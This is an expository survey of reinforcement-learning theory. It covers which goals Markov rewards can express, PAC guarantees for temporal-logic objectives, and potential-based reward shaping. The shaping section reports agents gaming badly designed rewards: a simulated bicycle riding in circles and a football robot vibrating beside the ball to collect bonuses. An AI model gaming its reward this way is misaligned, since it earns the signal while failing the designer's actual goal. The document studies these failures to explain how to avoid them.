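A reward model that scores a language model's finished answers takes the whole answer as input, so it works like the utility function $u$. Within one answer, temporal $\gamma$-indifference doesn't restrict which goals the reward model can represent, but the other four conditions still do.

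### Several objectives

Skalse and Abate ask whether a Markov reward with a fixed discount can express three families of goals that people might want. In the first family, the agent has several rewards and a rule for ranking policies by their values on each. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single reward produces the same ranking, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too.

The proof relies on the fact that a policy's value under any Markov reward is linear in its discounted action counts. If the policy's value under a single reward depends only on its values under the original rewards, that dependence must be linear. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar result in 1955 about combining individuals' preferences into a group preference.

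Suppose a delivery robot has a lexicographic goal. It should first minimise its risk of collision and then, only to break ties, maximise the number of parcels it delivers.

| Route | Collision risk | Parcels | Parcels − 1,000 × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footpath | 0% | 3 | 3 |
| Side street | 1% | 8 | −2 |
| Main road | 2% | 10 | −10 |

A weight of 1,000 on collisions ranks the three routes correctly, but it can give the wrong ranking when the robot chooses its route at random. If the robot takes the footpath 51% of the time and the main road otherwise, its risk is 0.98% and it delivers 6.43 parcels on average. The lexicographic rule ranks this above the side street because the risk is lower. The weighted sum ranks it below, with a score of −3.37 against the side street's −2.

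With a weight of 10,000, the mixture scores −91.57 and the side street scores −92, which is the right order. But if the robot takes the footpath 50.1% of the time, the mixture scores −93.31 and the order is wrong again. For any weight, there is some mixture with a risk so close to 1% that the order comes out wrong.

Lexicographic priority breaks continuity. If avoiding collisions always comes first, Alice prefers delivering three parcels safely to delivering ten with any risk of a collision. With no risk, she prefers delivering ten. Her preference flips as soon as the risk rises above zero, so no level of risk makes her indifferent. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that a goal which breaks only continuity can still be written as a more general kind of reward. The reward becomes a list of numbers in order of priority, the discount becomes a matrix,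 and the utility of a history follows the same rule as before. The paper also finds that the best policies keep many of the convenient properties they have under ordinary rewards.

Skalse and Abate's worst-objective rule ranks policies by how well each one does on the objective it serves worst. Suppose a truck carries ten barrels of water to two villages, and Alice judges each delivery plan by how much water reaches the village that gets less. Splitting the load between the villages means a longer drive, and two of the barrels leak on the way.

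| Plan | North (average barrels) | South (average barrels) | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the north | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All to the south | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Split | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between north and south | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The worst-objective rule ranks the coin toss above both sending everything north and sending everything south. No weighted sum can do this, because under any weighted sum the coin toss scores halfway between the two.

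This violates independence. The rule ranks sending everything north and sending everything south equally, so under independence the two plans should still rank equally after each is mixed half-and-half with sending everything south. But the first mixture is the coin toss, which scores 5, and the second is still the southern plan, which scores 0.

The best plan under this rule can also change after the toss. Before the toss, the best plan is to send the truck wherever the coin decides. Once the coin has come up north, following that plan scores 0, while splitting the load would score 4. Bowling and colleagues raise this kind of objection to constrained objectives, which maximise one reward while keeping the average of another above a limit. They argue that what an agent should do next shouldn't depend on past events that could have happened but didn't, and they find this principle much harder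 to reject than independence.

They also show that a constrained objective can reverse a preference between two plans when each is mixed with the same third plan. Suppose a taxi should earn as much as possible while keeping its average safety score at 0 or higher. Plan A earns 0.5 with a safety score of 0, and plan B earns 1 with a safety score of −1. A is better because B breaks the safety limit. If each is mixed equally with a plan that earns nothing and has a safety score of 1, both mixtures meet the limit. The mixture with B is then better because it earns 0.5, while the mixture with A earns 0.25.

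Alice might reply that a coin toss isn't fair to the villages, since one of them always gets nothing. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, distinguish between applying a rule to the average totals and applying it to each history's totals before averaging. With the second method, the coin toss scores 0 and the split scores 4. Each history now has its own utility, so the rule satisfies the first four conditions, including independence.

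The goal of delivering barrels to both the north and the south still breaks temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Delivering one barrel only to the north or only to the south has a utility of 0, while delivering one to each has a utility of 1. But the rule $u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)u(h)$ gives the two deliveries together a utility of $0+\gamma(t)\times 0=0$. A reward that depends on the history can be 0 for the first barrel and 1 for the second, but the agent's state then has to include the deliveries so far. Vamplew and colleagues warn that if the designer calculates the result only at the end of an attempt, the agent gets very sparse feedback and learns slowly.

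Weighted sums have trouble even choosing the split, because for any positive weights, sending the whole load to the village with the larger weight scores higher than splitting it. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that the best compromise between objectives may be one that no set of weights favours.

How much these failures of independence matter depends partly on whether the condition covers the agent's own random choices or only randomness in the environment. Some algorithms give an agent a bonus for acting unpredictably, which violates independence if the condition covers the agent's choices. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* restricts independence to randomness in the environment, which makes the bonus compatible with the conditions.

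### Aversion to risk

Many people would rather have a guaranteed prize of 5 than a 50% chance of 11 and otherwise nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this by applying a concave function to the prize, so that each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. Skalse and Abate ask whether a designer can apply such a function to the return by choosing a different Markov reward.

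Skalse and Abate prove that if two rewards share a fixed discount of at least 0.5 and rank every conceivable infinite sequence of states and actions in the same order, then one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. A designer who keeps the same discount and ranking therefore can't change the return in any other way. The proof requires a discount of at least 0.5 because sequences made from just two kinds of step can then produce every return between the lowest and the highest that those steps allow. They don't know whether the result also holds for lower discounts, but designers seldom use them.

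The result covers all conceivable sequences, although a given environment may allow only some of them. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, the state determines the whole history. The designer can then transform the returns as she likes, but she needs detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward wouldn't have the same effect in another environment.

Risk aversion of this kind satisfies the first four conditions, because each history has a utility. Whether it also satisfies temporal $\gamma$-indifference depends on the utility function. Suppose the utility of a total is its square root. An agent with nothing prefers a certain 5, with a utility of 2.24, to an even chance of 11 or nothing, with an average utility of 1.66. An agent that already has 100 prefers the gamble, because its average utility is 10.268 and the utility of taking the certain 5 is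 10.247. The agent's preference between the same two options depends on its past earnings, which violates temporal $\gamma$-indifference.

Exponential utility avoids this problem. Let each step $t$ bring a prize $c(t)$ of 0 or more, let $G(h)$ be the plain undiscounted sum of the prizes in $h$, and let $u(h)=1-e^{-\alpha G(h)}$, where a larger $\alpha$ means more aversion to risk. Then

$$u(t\cdot h)=1-e^{-\alpha c(t)}e^{-\alpha G(h)}=\underbrace{1-e^{-\alpha c(t)}}_{r(t)}+\underbrace{e^{-\alpha c(t)}}_{\gamma(t)}\,u(h).$$

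This is the rule that Bowling and colleagues require. The discount always lies between 0 and 1, and it is lower for larger prizes. With $\alpha=0.2$, a certain 5 has a utility of 0.63 and an even chance of 11 has 0.44, so the agent prefers the certain 5 however much it has already earned. The prizes can't be negative, because the discount would then exceed 1, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's memoryless condition allows but this rule does not. The rule also fails to hold if the prizes in $G$ are discounted at a fixed rate below 1, because each delay would then shrink the later prizes and make the agent more willing to gamble on them.

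A Markov reward can express exponential risk aversion if the discount may vary, but Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that it can't if the discount is fixed. Both results are correct because they count different things as a reward. With a varying discount, the agent either receives the discount as a second number at every step or receives rewards that the designer has already discounted. In the second case, the agent gets a single number at each step, but that number depends on what it collected earlier, so two prizes of 5 give rewards of 0.63 and then 0.23.

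Bowling and colleagues discuss another form of risk aversion, which subtracts a penalty for variance from the average return. In one example, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to add 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They argue that a reward can't express this goal because the goal violates temporal $\gamma$-indifference, and they suggest adding memory to the state.

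Memory can produce the right choice here, but the variance penalty also violates independence. With a penalty of three times the variance, a guaranteed 1 is better than a guaranteed 0. Mixing each equally with a guaranteed 0 turns the first into a fair gamble between 0 and 1, which scores $0.5-3\times0.25=-0.25$. The second still scores 0, so it is now better. A reward that depends on the whole history can't reproduce that ranking, because it ranks options only by their average reward.

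### "You should always be able to return"

Skalse and Abate's third family is modal tasks, which depend on what an agent could do as well as on what it does. Their main example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to where it started, whether or not it ever does.

Suppose a robot passes through a door and never tries to come back. In one building the door opens from both sides, and in another it locks behind the robot. If the lock isn't visible, the robot's history of observations and actions is the same in both buildings, but Alice is satisfied only in the first. Her goal therefore isn't a preference between histories, and the five conditions don't apply to it.

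In any one building, she can solve the problem by listing the places from which the robot can't return and penalising it for entering them. Skalse and Abate prove that this always works for a single known environment. They also prove that no single ordinary reward works in every environment, unless the goal doesn't actually depend on the environment's transitions.

Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to observe more than the agent does. If Alice can see which doors lock, she can tell the two histories apart and reward them differently. But someone still has to find out which doors lock. Skalse and Abate object that listing them takes a lot of work and detailed knowledge of the environment, whereas reinforcement learning is meant for setting tasks in environments that nobody has mapped.

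A designer might tell a robot to avoid places from which it could quickly reach an unsafe state, because the simulation it trains in may underestimate some dangers. This instruction makes the robot keep a margin for those errors, which an instruction to avoid only the unsafe states would not.

Skalse and Abate outline a method for learning modal tasks. The agent learns how to do its main task and, at the same time, how well it could get back to the start from each state. Its reward for the main task shrinks towards 0 in states from which it can't return. The agent estimates this reward from its own experience, so the reward changes as the agent learns. Skalse and Abate expect the method to converge in small environments but haven't implemented it.

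### The right optimum or the right ordering

These verdicts also depend on what counts as expressing a goal. Skalse and Abate want the reward to rank all policies correctly, because real learners usually stop short of the best one. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) adds that a reward that ranks all policies correctly is more likely to give an effective training signal than one that only gets the best policy right.

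This adds an assumption about learning to the definition of expressivity, which otherwise doesn't involve a learner. If every agent could find the optimum, this reason for caring about the rest of the ordering would no longer apply. Abel and colleagues' reason still would, since Alice may care which kinds of bad behaviour are worse.

Whether a reward can express the delivery robot's goal depends on whether it has to rank every policy correctly or only make the right one optimal. Any weight above 500 makes the footpath the best policy, even when the robot may choose its route at random. In any finite environment, a large enough weight makes the right policy optimal for a lexicographic goal, but the designer has to know enough about the environment to choose that weight. A single reward can't reproduce the full ordering, though its errors can be small. With a weight of 1,000, the reward wrongly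 scored a policy with a 1% collision risk above one with a 0.98% risk. Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent can lose when a single reward approximates a goal that the reward can't express.

For the water truck, both standards give the same answer, and the error is much larger. When the worst-objective rule applies to averages, the coin toss is the best policy. No Markov reward can make it the only optimal policy, because any reward that makes it optimal also makes sending everything north optimal. A learner could therefore find an optimal policy that always leaves the southern village without water. Skalse and Abate give a similar example from rock, paper, scissors, where no Markov reward makes playing each move a third of the time the only optimal policy.

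A designer could switch to a more expressive way of stating goals. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 of them, including temporal logic and reward machines, which add a small memory to the reward. Some can express tasks that others can't. The most expressive can express everything that the rest can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no practical method can optimise them in general.

### The dispute over the reward hypothesis

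Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, argue that intelligence and its abilities can arise from maximising reward in a rich environment. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception to find nuts, memory to recover them and some social skill to mislead thieves. They distinguish this claim from Sutton's reward hypothesis. Their claim would still hold if no reward could express some goals, because it requires only that some rewards lead to intelligent behaviour. They suggest that the choice of reward may matter little.

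Silver and colleagues make one claim about representation, which is that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse utilities. Skalse and Abate's theorem confirms the claim about weighted combinations, and shows that Markov rewards can't represent any other way of combining objectives. The claim about risk is false for Markov rewards with a fixed discount. But Silver and colleagues let the environment respond to the whole history and treat the reward as one of the environment's outputs, so the reward can depend on the whole history too. Such a reward can represent any utility function over histories, including a risk-averse one.

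Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single number isn't enough. They argue that the general case is a list of rewards, and that a single reward is a list with one entry. Sutton disagrees. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley say he told them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley argue for separate rewards partly because of what an agent can learn from them. An agent that receives separate rewards for speed and safety can learn about both, even if safety currently has little weight. If Alice later gives safety more weight, this agent can adapt almost at once, whereas an agent that has seen only the weighted sum has to collect new experience. This is a reason to keep the rewards separate even when a weighted sum expresses the goal exactly. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that learning from several rewards generally takes more computation.

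Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology, since animals must balance hunger, thirst, pain and other drives. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts their conclusion but does not accept this argument for it. A fixed formula can combine many drives into one number, and if their importance changes with circumstances, the state can include those circumstances. The paper attributes the difficulty to drives that work like minimum requirements. As the taxi example shows, a limit on an average can break independence.

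*The Reward Hypothesis is False* (2022) goes further and presents the multi-objective, risk-averse and modal families as a disproof of Sutton's hypothesis. The disproof concerns scalar Markov rewards, but Sutton's wording specifies only a "received scalar signal", which need not be Markov. A signal that depends on the history can express the concave utilities and the version of the worst-objective rule that scores each history. Lexicographic priority, modal tasks and rules about averages are still counterexamples.

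Bowling and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis holds for Markov rewards exactly when goals meet the five conditions, given their definitions of a goal and a reward. They argue that evidence that people often choose irrationally doesn't refute this, because people can pursue a rational goal badly. Someone who rejects the hypothesis then has to defend a goal that breaks one of the conditions or isn't a preference between histories. The instruction to stay able to return is easier to defend than a rule that makes an agent abandon its own plan after a coin toss. Skalse and Abate reply that the conditions are hard to use in practice, and that a designer can apply results about particular families of goals more directly.

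Abel and Ho point out that the definitions are choices too. Bowling and colleagues rank one policy above another if, from some point on, Alice always prefers the histories it produces. Suppose one policy's running total of reward goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and another's goes 0, 1, 0, 1, both repeating forever. The policies alternate in the lead, so this definition can't rank them, even though Alice can rank any two finite histories.

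## Goals that can be stated exactly but not learned with a guarantee

Alice wants a robot to reach a goal, however long it takes. Without discounting, a reward of 1 on arrival represents this exactly, because the value of a policy is then its probability of ever reaching the goal. Similarly, a reward of −1 for entering the fire represents "never enter the fire". But for both goals, no learner is guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy in every environment after a number of samples fixed in advance.

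### Temporal logic and PAC guarantees

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating such goals. A formula combines facts about the current state, such as "the robot is at the goal", using words like "and" and "not" and four operators, X (at the next step), F (eventually), G (always) and U (until). "Eventually reach the goal" is F *goal*, and "never enter the fire" is G not *fire*. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) writes the task of swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there as F G *up*. An infinite trajectory either satisfies a formula or violates it, and the value of a policy is the probability that its trajectory satisfies the formula.

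Some formulas have a finite horizon, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to settle whether they hold. For example, the first 100 steps settle whether the robot reaches the goal within 100 steps. F *goal*, which requires only that the robot eventually reach the goal, has no finite horizon, because a robot that has wandered for a million steps may still arrive. The requirement to always avoid the fire has none either, since the robot may still enter the fire after a million safe steps.

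In a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, Alice chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. After $N$ samples, each of which is one observed step, the learner must output a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, with probability at least $1-\delta$. $N$ may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, the goal and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them.

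Ordinary rewards have such guarantees if they are discounted or stop at a fixed horizon. For a small environment with $S$ states, $A$ actions and horizon $H$, the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a sample requirement that grows as $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula can be learned with a PAC guarantee if and only if it has a finite horizon. To show that finite-horizon formulas can be learned, they reduce them to ordinary rewards, adding memory to the state to track the formula. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently prove that no PAC guarantee is possible for reaching a goal or for staying safe.

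### A chance of one in a million

Suppose a locked door stands between the robot and the goal, and there are two levers. One has a one-in-a-million chance of opening the door on each pull, and the other never opens it. Always pulling the left lever has a value of 1 if that lever works and 0 if it doesn't. But a thousand pulls have at most a 0.1% chance of opening the door, so they will almost never show which lever works.

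This alone doesn't rule out a guarantee, because the robot can alternate between the levers and will eventually open the door with probability 1, whichever lever works. In the environments that Yang and colleagues use, the wrong action is dangerous. One lever takes the robot to the goal with probability $p$ per pull, and the other drops it with the same probability into a pit it can't leave. Otherwise nothing happens. The left lever leads to the goal in the first environment, and the right lever does in the second.

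The proof has three steps.

1. Every policy eventually leaves the room with the levers. The lever it pulls at that moment leads to the goal in one environment and to the pit in the other, so its chances of success in the two environments add up to 1. The best policy in each environment has a value of 1. With a tolerance below 0.5, no policy is near-optimal in both.
2. Until the robot leaves the room, both environments produce the same data. A learner that has seen no exit can only guess, and in at least one of the environments it guesses wrong at least half the time.
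3. The chance of seeing no exit in $N$ samples is at least $(1-p)^N$, so in that environment the learner fails with probability at least $\tfrac12(1-p)^N$. Keeping this at or below $\delta$ requires

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, the learner needs about 1,600 samples if $p$ is one in a thousand, 1.6 million if it is one in a million and 1.6 billion if it is one in a billion. No single $N$ is enough for every $p$. The bound holds even if the learner can try any action in any state without first having to reach that state.

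To cover every other infinite-horizon formula, Yang and colleagues replace the room, the goal and the pit with chains and loops of states, so each environment becomes a family of environments. Every such formula has a pattern that gives one result if a trajectory repeats it forever and the opposite result if the trajectory breaks it, which can happen at any time. For "never enter the fire", the pattern is staying out of the fire, and a single step into it violates the formula. For "eventually reach the goal", the pattern is wandering without reaching the goal, which violates the formula if it continues forever, but one step into the goal satisfies it. The researchers label the states so that one exit continues the pattern and the other breaks it. The learner then has to tell the exits apart, which is as hard as before.

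They also tested existing algorithms for LTL goals on the room with the levers. They varied $p$ from 0.1 down to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000, and measured how often each algorithm found a policy within 0.1 of the best. For each $p$, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 as samples increased, but the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as $p$ fell. Someone who doesn't know $p$ therefore can't tell when they have enough samples to stop.

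### What discounting buys

Now suppose Alice discounts the reward for reaching the goal. Pulling the correct lever has a value $V = p + (1-p)\gamma V$, which gives

$$V = \frac{p}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

With $p$ at one in a million and $\gamma = 0.99$, this value is about 0.0001, and the wrong lever's value is 0. Discounting makes late success nearly worthless, so if Alice's tolerance is 0.01, both levers are near-optimal and the problem is learnable without any samples.

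More generally, exits below a certain probability no longer matter, and the learner can calculate that threshold from $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$. Any exit likely enough to matter will probably show up within a known number of samples. For a tolerance of 0.01 and a failure probability of 0.1, the room with the levers gives these figures:

| Discount | Value of the correct lever when $p$ is one in a million | Smallest $p$ that matters | Samples that are enough for every $p$ |
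|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 | 16,000 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 1.6 million |
| 0.999999 | 0.5 | 1 in 100 million | 160 million |
| none | 1 | any | no finite number |

Alice can bring the reward closer to her goal by raising the discount factor, but she then needs more samples.

Discounting can also change which policy is best. Suppose the robot can walk down a safe corridor that reaches the goal after 500 steps, or jump across a gap, which has a 1% chance of reaching the goal in one step and otherwise destroys the robot. Alice prefers the corridor because it always succeeds. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the corridor is worth $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.007, which is less than the jump's value of about 0.01. A higher discount factor fixes this case, but a longer corridor brings the problem back. Alur and colleagues prove that no translation into discounted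 rewards that doesn't use the transition probabilities can ensure that a near-optimal policy for the reward is also near-optimal for reaching a goal or staying safe.

A designer can instead discount the logic itself. In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) study a version in which reaching the goal at step $n$ scores $\lambda^n$, and first entering the fire at step $n$ scores $1-\lambda^n$. They prove that this version can be learned with a PAC guarantee. The formulas are written the same way as before, but "eventually" now means "as soon as possible" and "never" means "as late as possible". With $\lambda = 0.99$, a robot that is certain to enter the fire at step 1,000 scores 0.99996, while a robot that never enters it scores 1. Such a small difference may be acceptable to someone who wants a machine to last, but probably not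 to someone who wants to prevent a disaster.

### Which objectives have a guarantee

Discounted rewards, discounted logic and finite horizons all limit how much the distant future matters. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) generalize this in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*. An objective gives every infinite trajectory a score. It is uniformly continuous if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a horizon $H$ such that any two trajectories that agree for the first $H$ steps have scores within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Discounted arrival at the goal is uniformly continuous; with a discount of 0.99 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 459 steps are enough. "Eventually reach the goal" is not uniformly continuous, because two trajectories can agree for a million steps and still score 0 and 1.

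Every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. The proof cuts each trajectory off at step $H$ and scores it as if one fixed state and action repeated forever from then on, which changes each score by at most a small amount. It then treats the whole history so far as the state and gives the agent its reward at step $H$, so a known algorithm for finite horizons can learn the objective.

The same holds for any computable objective, meaning one whose score a program can compute to any requested accuracy by reading the trajectory step by step. The program must output the score after finitely many steps, so later steps can't change it by much. No program can do this for "eventually reach the goal", because the goal could still be reached after the program outputs 0.

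These guarantees may be useless in practice. The 2023 definition requires only some finite bound, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon. With ten states, four actions and 459 steps, there are more than $10^{700}$ histories. The condition determines whether a guarantee is possible, but a practical learner has to exploit more structure than the proof uses.

Yang and colleagues apply the condition to a reward scheme from *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019). The scheme tracks the formula with an automaton, a small memory that moves between states as the agent acts. Each time the automaton enters an accepting state, the agent gets a reward of $1-\gamma_1$, and the scheme discounts everything later by $\gamma_1$. In other states the agent gets no reward and the discount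 is $\gamma_2$, so the discount depends on the step. As both discounts approach 1, the best policy under the scheme becomes the best policy for the formula.

The scheme is PAC-learnable for any fixed pair of discounts, but that guarantee covers only the scheme's own score. The discounts that would make its best policy also best for the formula depend on the unknown transition probabilities. In the lever experiment, the scheme needed more and more samples as $p$ fell. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the experiment judged policies by the original formula.

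### Average reward instead of discounting

Another way to keep the original goal is to maximise the average reward per step over an infinite run, which gives late steps as much weight as early ones. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) translates every LTL formula into an average reward, but the reward needs memory.

One example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. Under a Markov reward, a car that visits once and then circles elsewhere forever has the same average reward as a car that only circles, because one visit doesn't change an average over infinitely many steps. A reward with memory can count the visits and give 1 per step after the first visit until there is a second. A car that visits exactly once then averages 1, however late it goes, and a car that never visits, or visits again, averages 0.

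The general translation doesn't need the transition probabilities. Its memory records the transitions the agent has seen, and the reward is 1 while the agent keeps to a loop that appears to satisfy the formula. Any policy that maximizes the average reward also maximizes the chance of satisfying the formula, and any policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best satisfies the formula with a probability within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The memory can be exponentially large.

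The translation doesn't guarantee when learning will finish. Le and colleagues solve a series of discounted problems. In round $k$, the discount is $1-1/k$, the tolerance is $1/k$ and the failure probability is $1/k^2$. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and every policy produced from some round on is optimal. But nobody can calculate that round in advance, and average rewards have no PAC guarantee in general either.

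Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, translate goals into rewards for an agent that learns over a single life without resets. They assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out pits it can't escape. They also consider only goals that no finite stretch of behaviour can spoil, such as "eventually reach the goal" but not "never enter the fire". Their method converges to an optimal policy, but again with no bound on how long this takes.

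### Worst cases and ordinary environments

The impossibility theorem concerns guarantees that must hold in every environment. A designer who knows something about the environment can still get a guarantee. If Alice knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%, the lower bound for the levers falls to 160 samples. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in an algorithm for designers who don't know the smallest transition probability. In stage $k$, the algorithm assumes that this probability is at least $1/2^k$. The assumption eventually becomes true, and with probability 1 the algorithm produces only optimal policies from some stage on.

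That stage depends on the gap in value between the best policy and the next best. For ten states, four actions and probabilities in multiples of 0.1, the worst-case bound on this gap is about $10^{-110}$, and the algorithm's tolerance would become that small only around stage 366. On nine standard benchmarks, the policies reached their final quality at a median of stage 2. On one of the nine, the upper and lower bounds on the value, which the algorithm needs to show that a policy is good, began to converge only around stage 16, long after it had found a good policy.

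Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, report even faster learning on the same benchmarks. Their algorithm is Q-learning without a discount, and it converges in the limit if the agent can't keep an episode going forever. In six benchmarks where the best policy is certain to reach the goal, the algorithm estimated the value of the starting state correctly within 215 samples. These six are easy because the first success sets the estimates along the whole path to 1, the correct value. Where the correct value was 0.5, the algorithm needed about ten million samples to get within 0.01. In another benchmark, the best chance of reaching the goal is only 0.00002. The algorithm starts with an estimate of 0, so it counted as accurate after one sample, but after 36 hours its error was still as large as the value itself.

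Worst-case results are also discouraging for ordinary rewards. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a lower bound that can reach $A^H/\varepsilon^2$ samples when nothing limits the number of states or candidate policies. With four actions and a horizon of 20, $A^H$ alone is about a trillion. People use reinforcement learning successfully anyway, so a bad worst case is a weak reason to abandon a goal. Still, Alice can calculate the trillion before training starts, whereas no such number exists for "eventually reach the goal".

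A designer who needs a learning guarantee can set a deadline. "Reach the goal within 10,000 steps" has a finite horizon and therefore a guarantee, although the standard bound grows a thousandfold when the deadline is ten times longer. Unlike a discount, a deadline doesn't favour a risky jump over a safe corridor if the corridor is short enough to cross in time.

The theorem matters more for safety than for reaching goals. Designers seldom give a robot a goal that it reaches only once in a million steps, but ordinary environments often carry a small risk of an accident, even when nobody has designed them to make learning fail. A robot with a 0.1% chance of entering a fire at each step has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 training steps without entering it. If the robot then works for another 10,000 steps, it will almost certainly enter the fire.

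## Potential-based shaping: the same goal, taught differently

When an agent rarely reaches its goal by chance, designers often add bonuses for progress, which is called reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, and the agent learned to ride in small circles.

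Suppose the bonus is 1 for each metre closer to the goal, with no penalty for moving away, and the goal is 1,000 metres away. A circle 10 metres across brings the bicycle 10 metres closer and then takes it 10 metres back, so each lap earns 10. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 and ends the attempt. Without discounting, the agent earns more than that after 101 laps, and it can keep circling indefinitely.

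*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar failure with a football-playing robot. Its designers rewarded it for touching the ball, and it learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate.

People make the same mistake when they teach. Abel and Ho give the example of a marathon runner who rewards herself for beating the previous day's time. Unless she also penalises herself for getting slower, she earns the most reward by alternating slow and fast days. They call this exploiting a positive reward cycle, and credit the idea to Ho, Cushman and colleagues. Their 2019 study, *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, found that the rewards people give while teaching can create loops that a reward-maximising learner exploits. A teacher praises a correct step to tell the learner it is right, but an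 agent that adds up the praise can go back and repeat the step to collect more.

### Why the goal survives

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known shaping failures to bonuses of the wrong form and found a form that is safe. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is usually a guess at how promising the state is. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the ordinary reward plus

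$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

An agent that visits states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$ collects a discounted total of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ also disappears if the attempt ends in a state with potential 0. If the attempt never ends, the term shrinks towards 0, provided that $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, and the agent's actions can't change it. Every policy's value from a given start therefore shifts by the same constant, so the ordering of policies stays the same.

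The argument also works from any later state. If $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, then shaping changes it to

$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s).$$

All the actions in a state lose the same amount, so the best one is still the best.

On the three-rung ladder with $\gamma = 0.9$, suppose the potential is 0 on the ground, 0.3 on the first rung, 0.6 on the second and 0 at the top, where the attempt ends. A robot that always climbs now earns 0.27, 0.24 and 0.4 on its three steps. Its return is $0.27+0.9\times0.24+0.81\times0.4=0.81$, the same as before. A robot that climbs one rung and lets go earns 0.27 and then loses 0.3. Discounting reduces that loss to 0.27, so the two steps add nothing to its return.

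### Loops can still pay

A single step of a loop can earn a positive shaping reward, as the first step of the detour does. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) writes that no complete cycle of states yields a net benefit from potential-based shaping. This is true without discounting, because every loop then earns a total of exactly 0. With discounting, a loop of $n$ steps that starts and ends in $s$ earns $-(1-\gamma^n)\Phi(s)$, which is positive whenever $\Phi(s)$ is negative.

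For example, suppose the potential is −10 everywhere except at the top of the ladder, where it is 0. Every step that doesn't reach the top earns $0.9\times(-10)+10=1$, including every step of a loop. A robot that never reaches the top earns 1 per step forever, which is worth 10 after discounting. A robot that climbs straight up earns 1, 1 and then 10 for the last step, which is worth $1+0.9+8.1=10$. Looping therefore earns no more in total than any other behaviour.

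### Bonuses of other forms

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or multiplying by a positive constant may make the wrong policy optimal. A designer who knows the environment can often use a cruder bonus without causing this problem.

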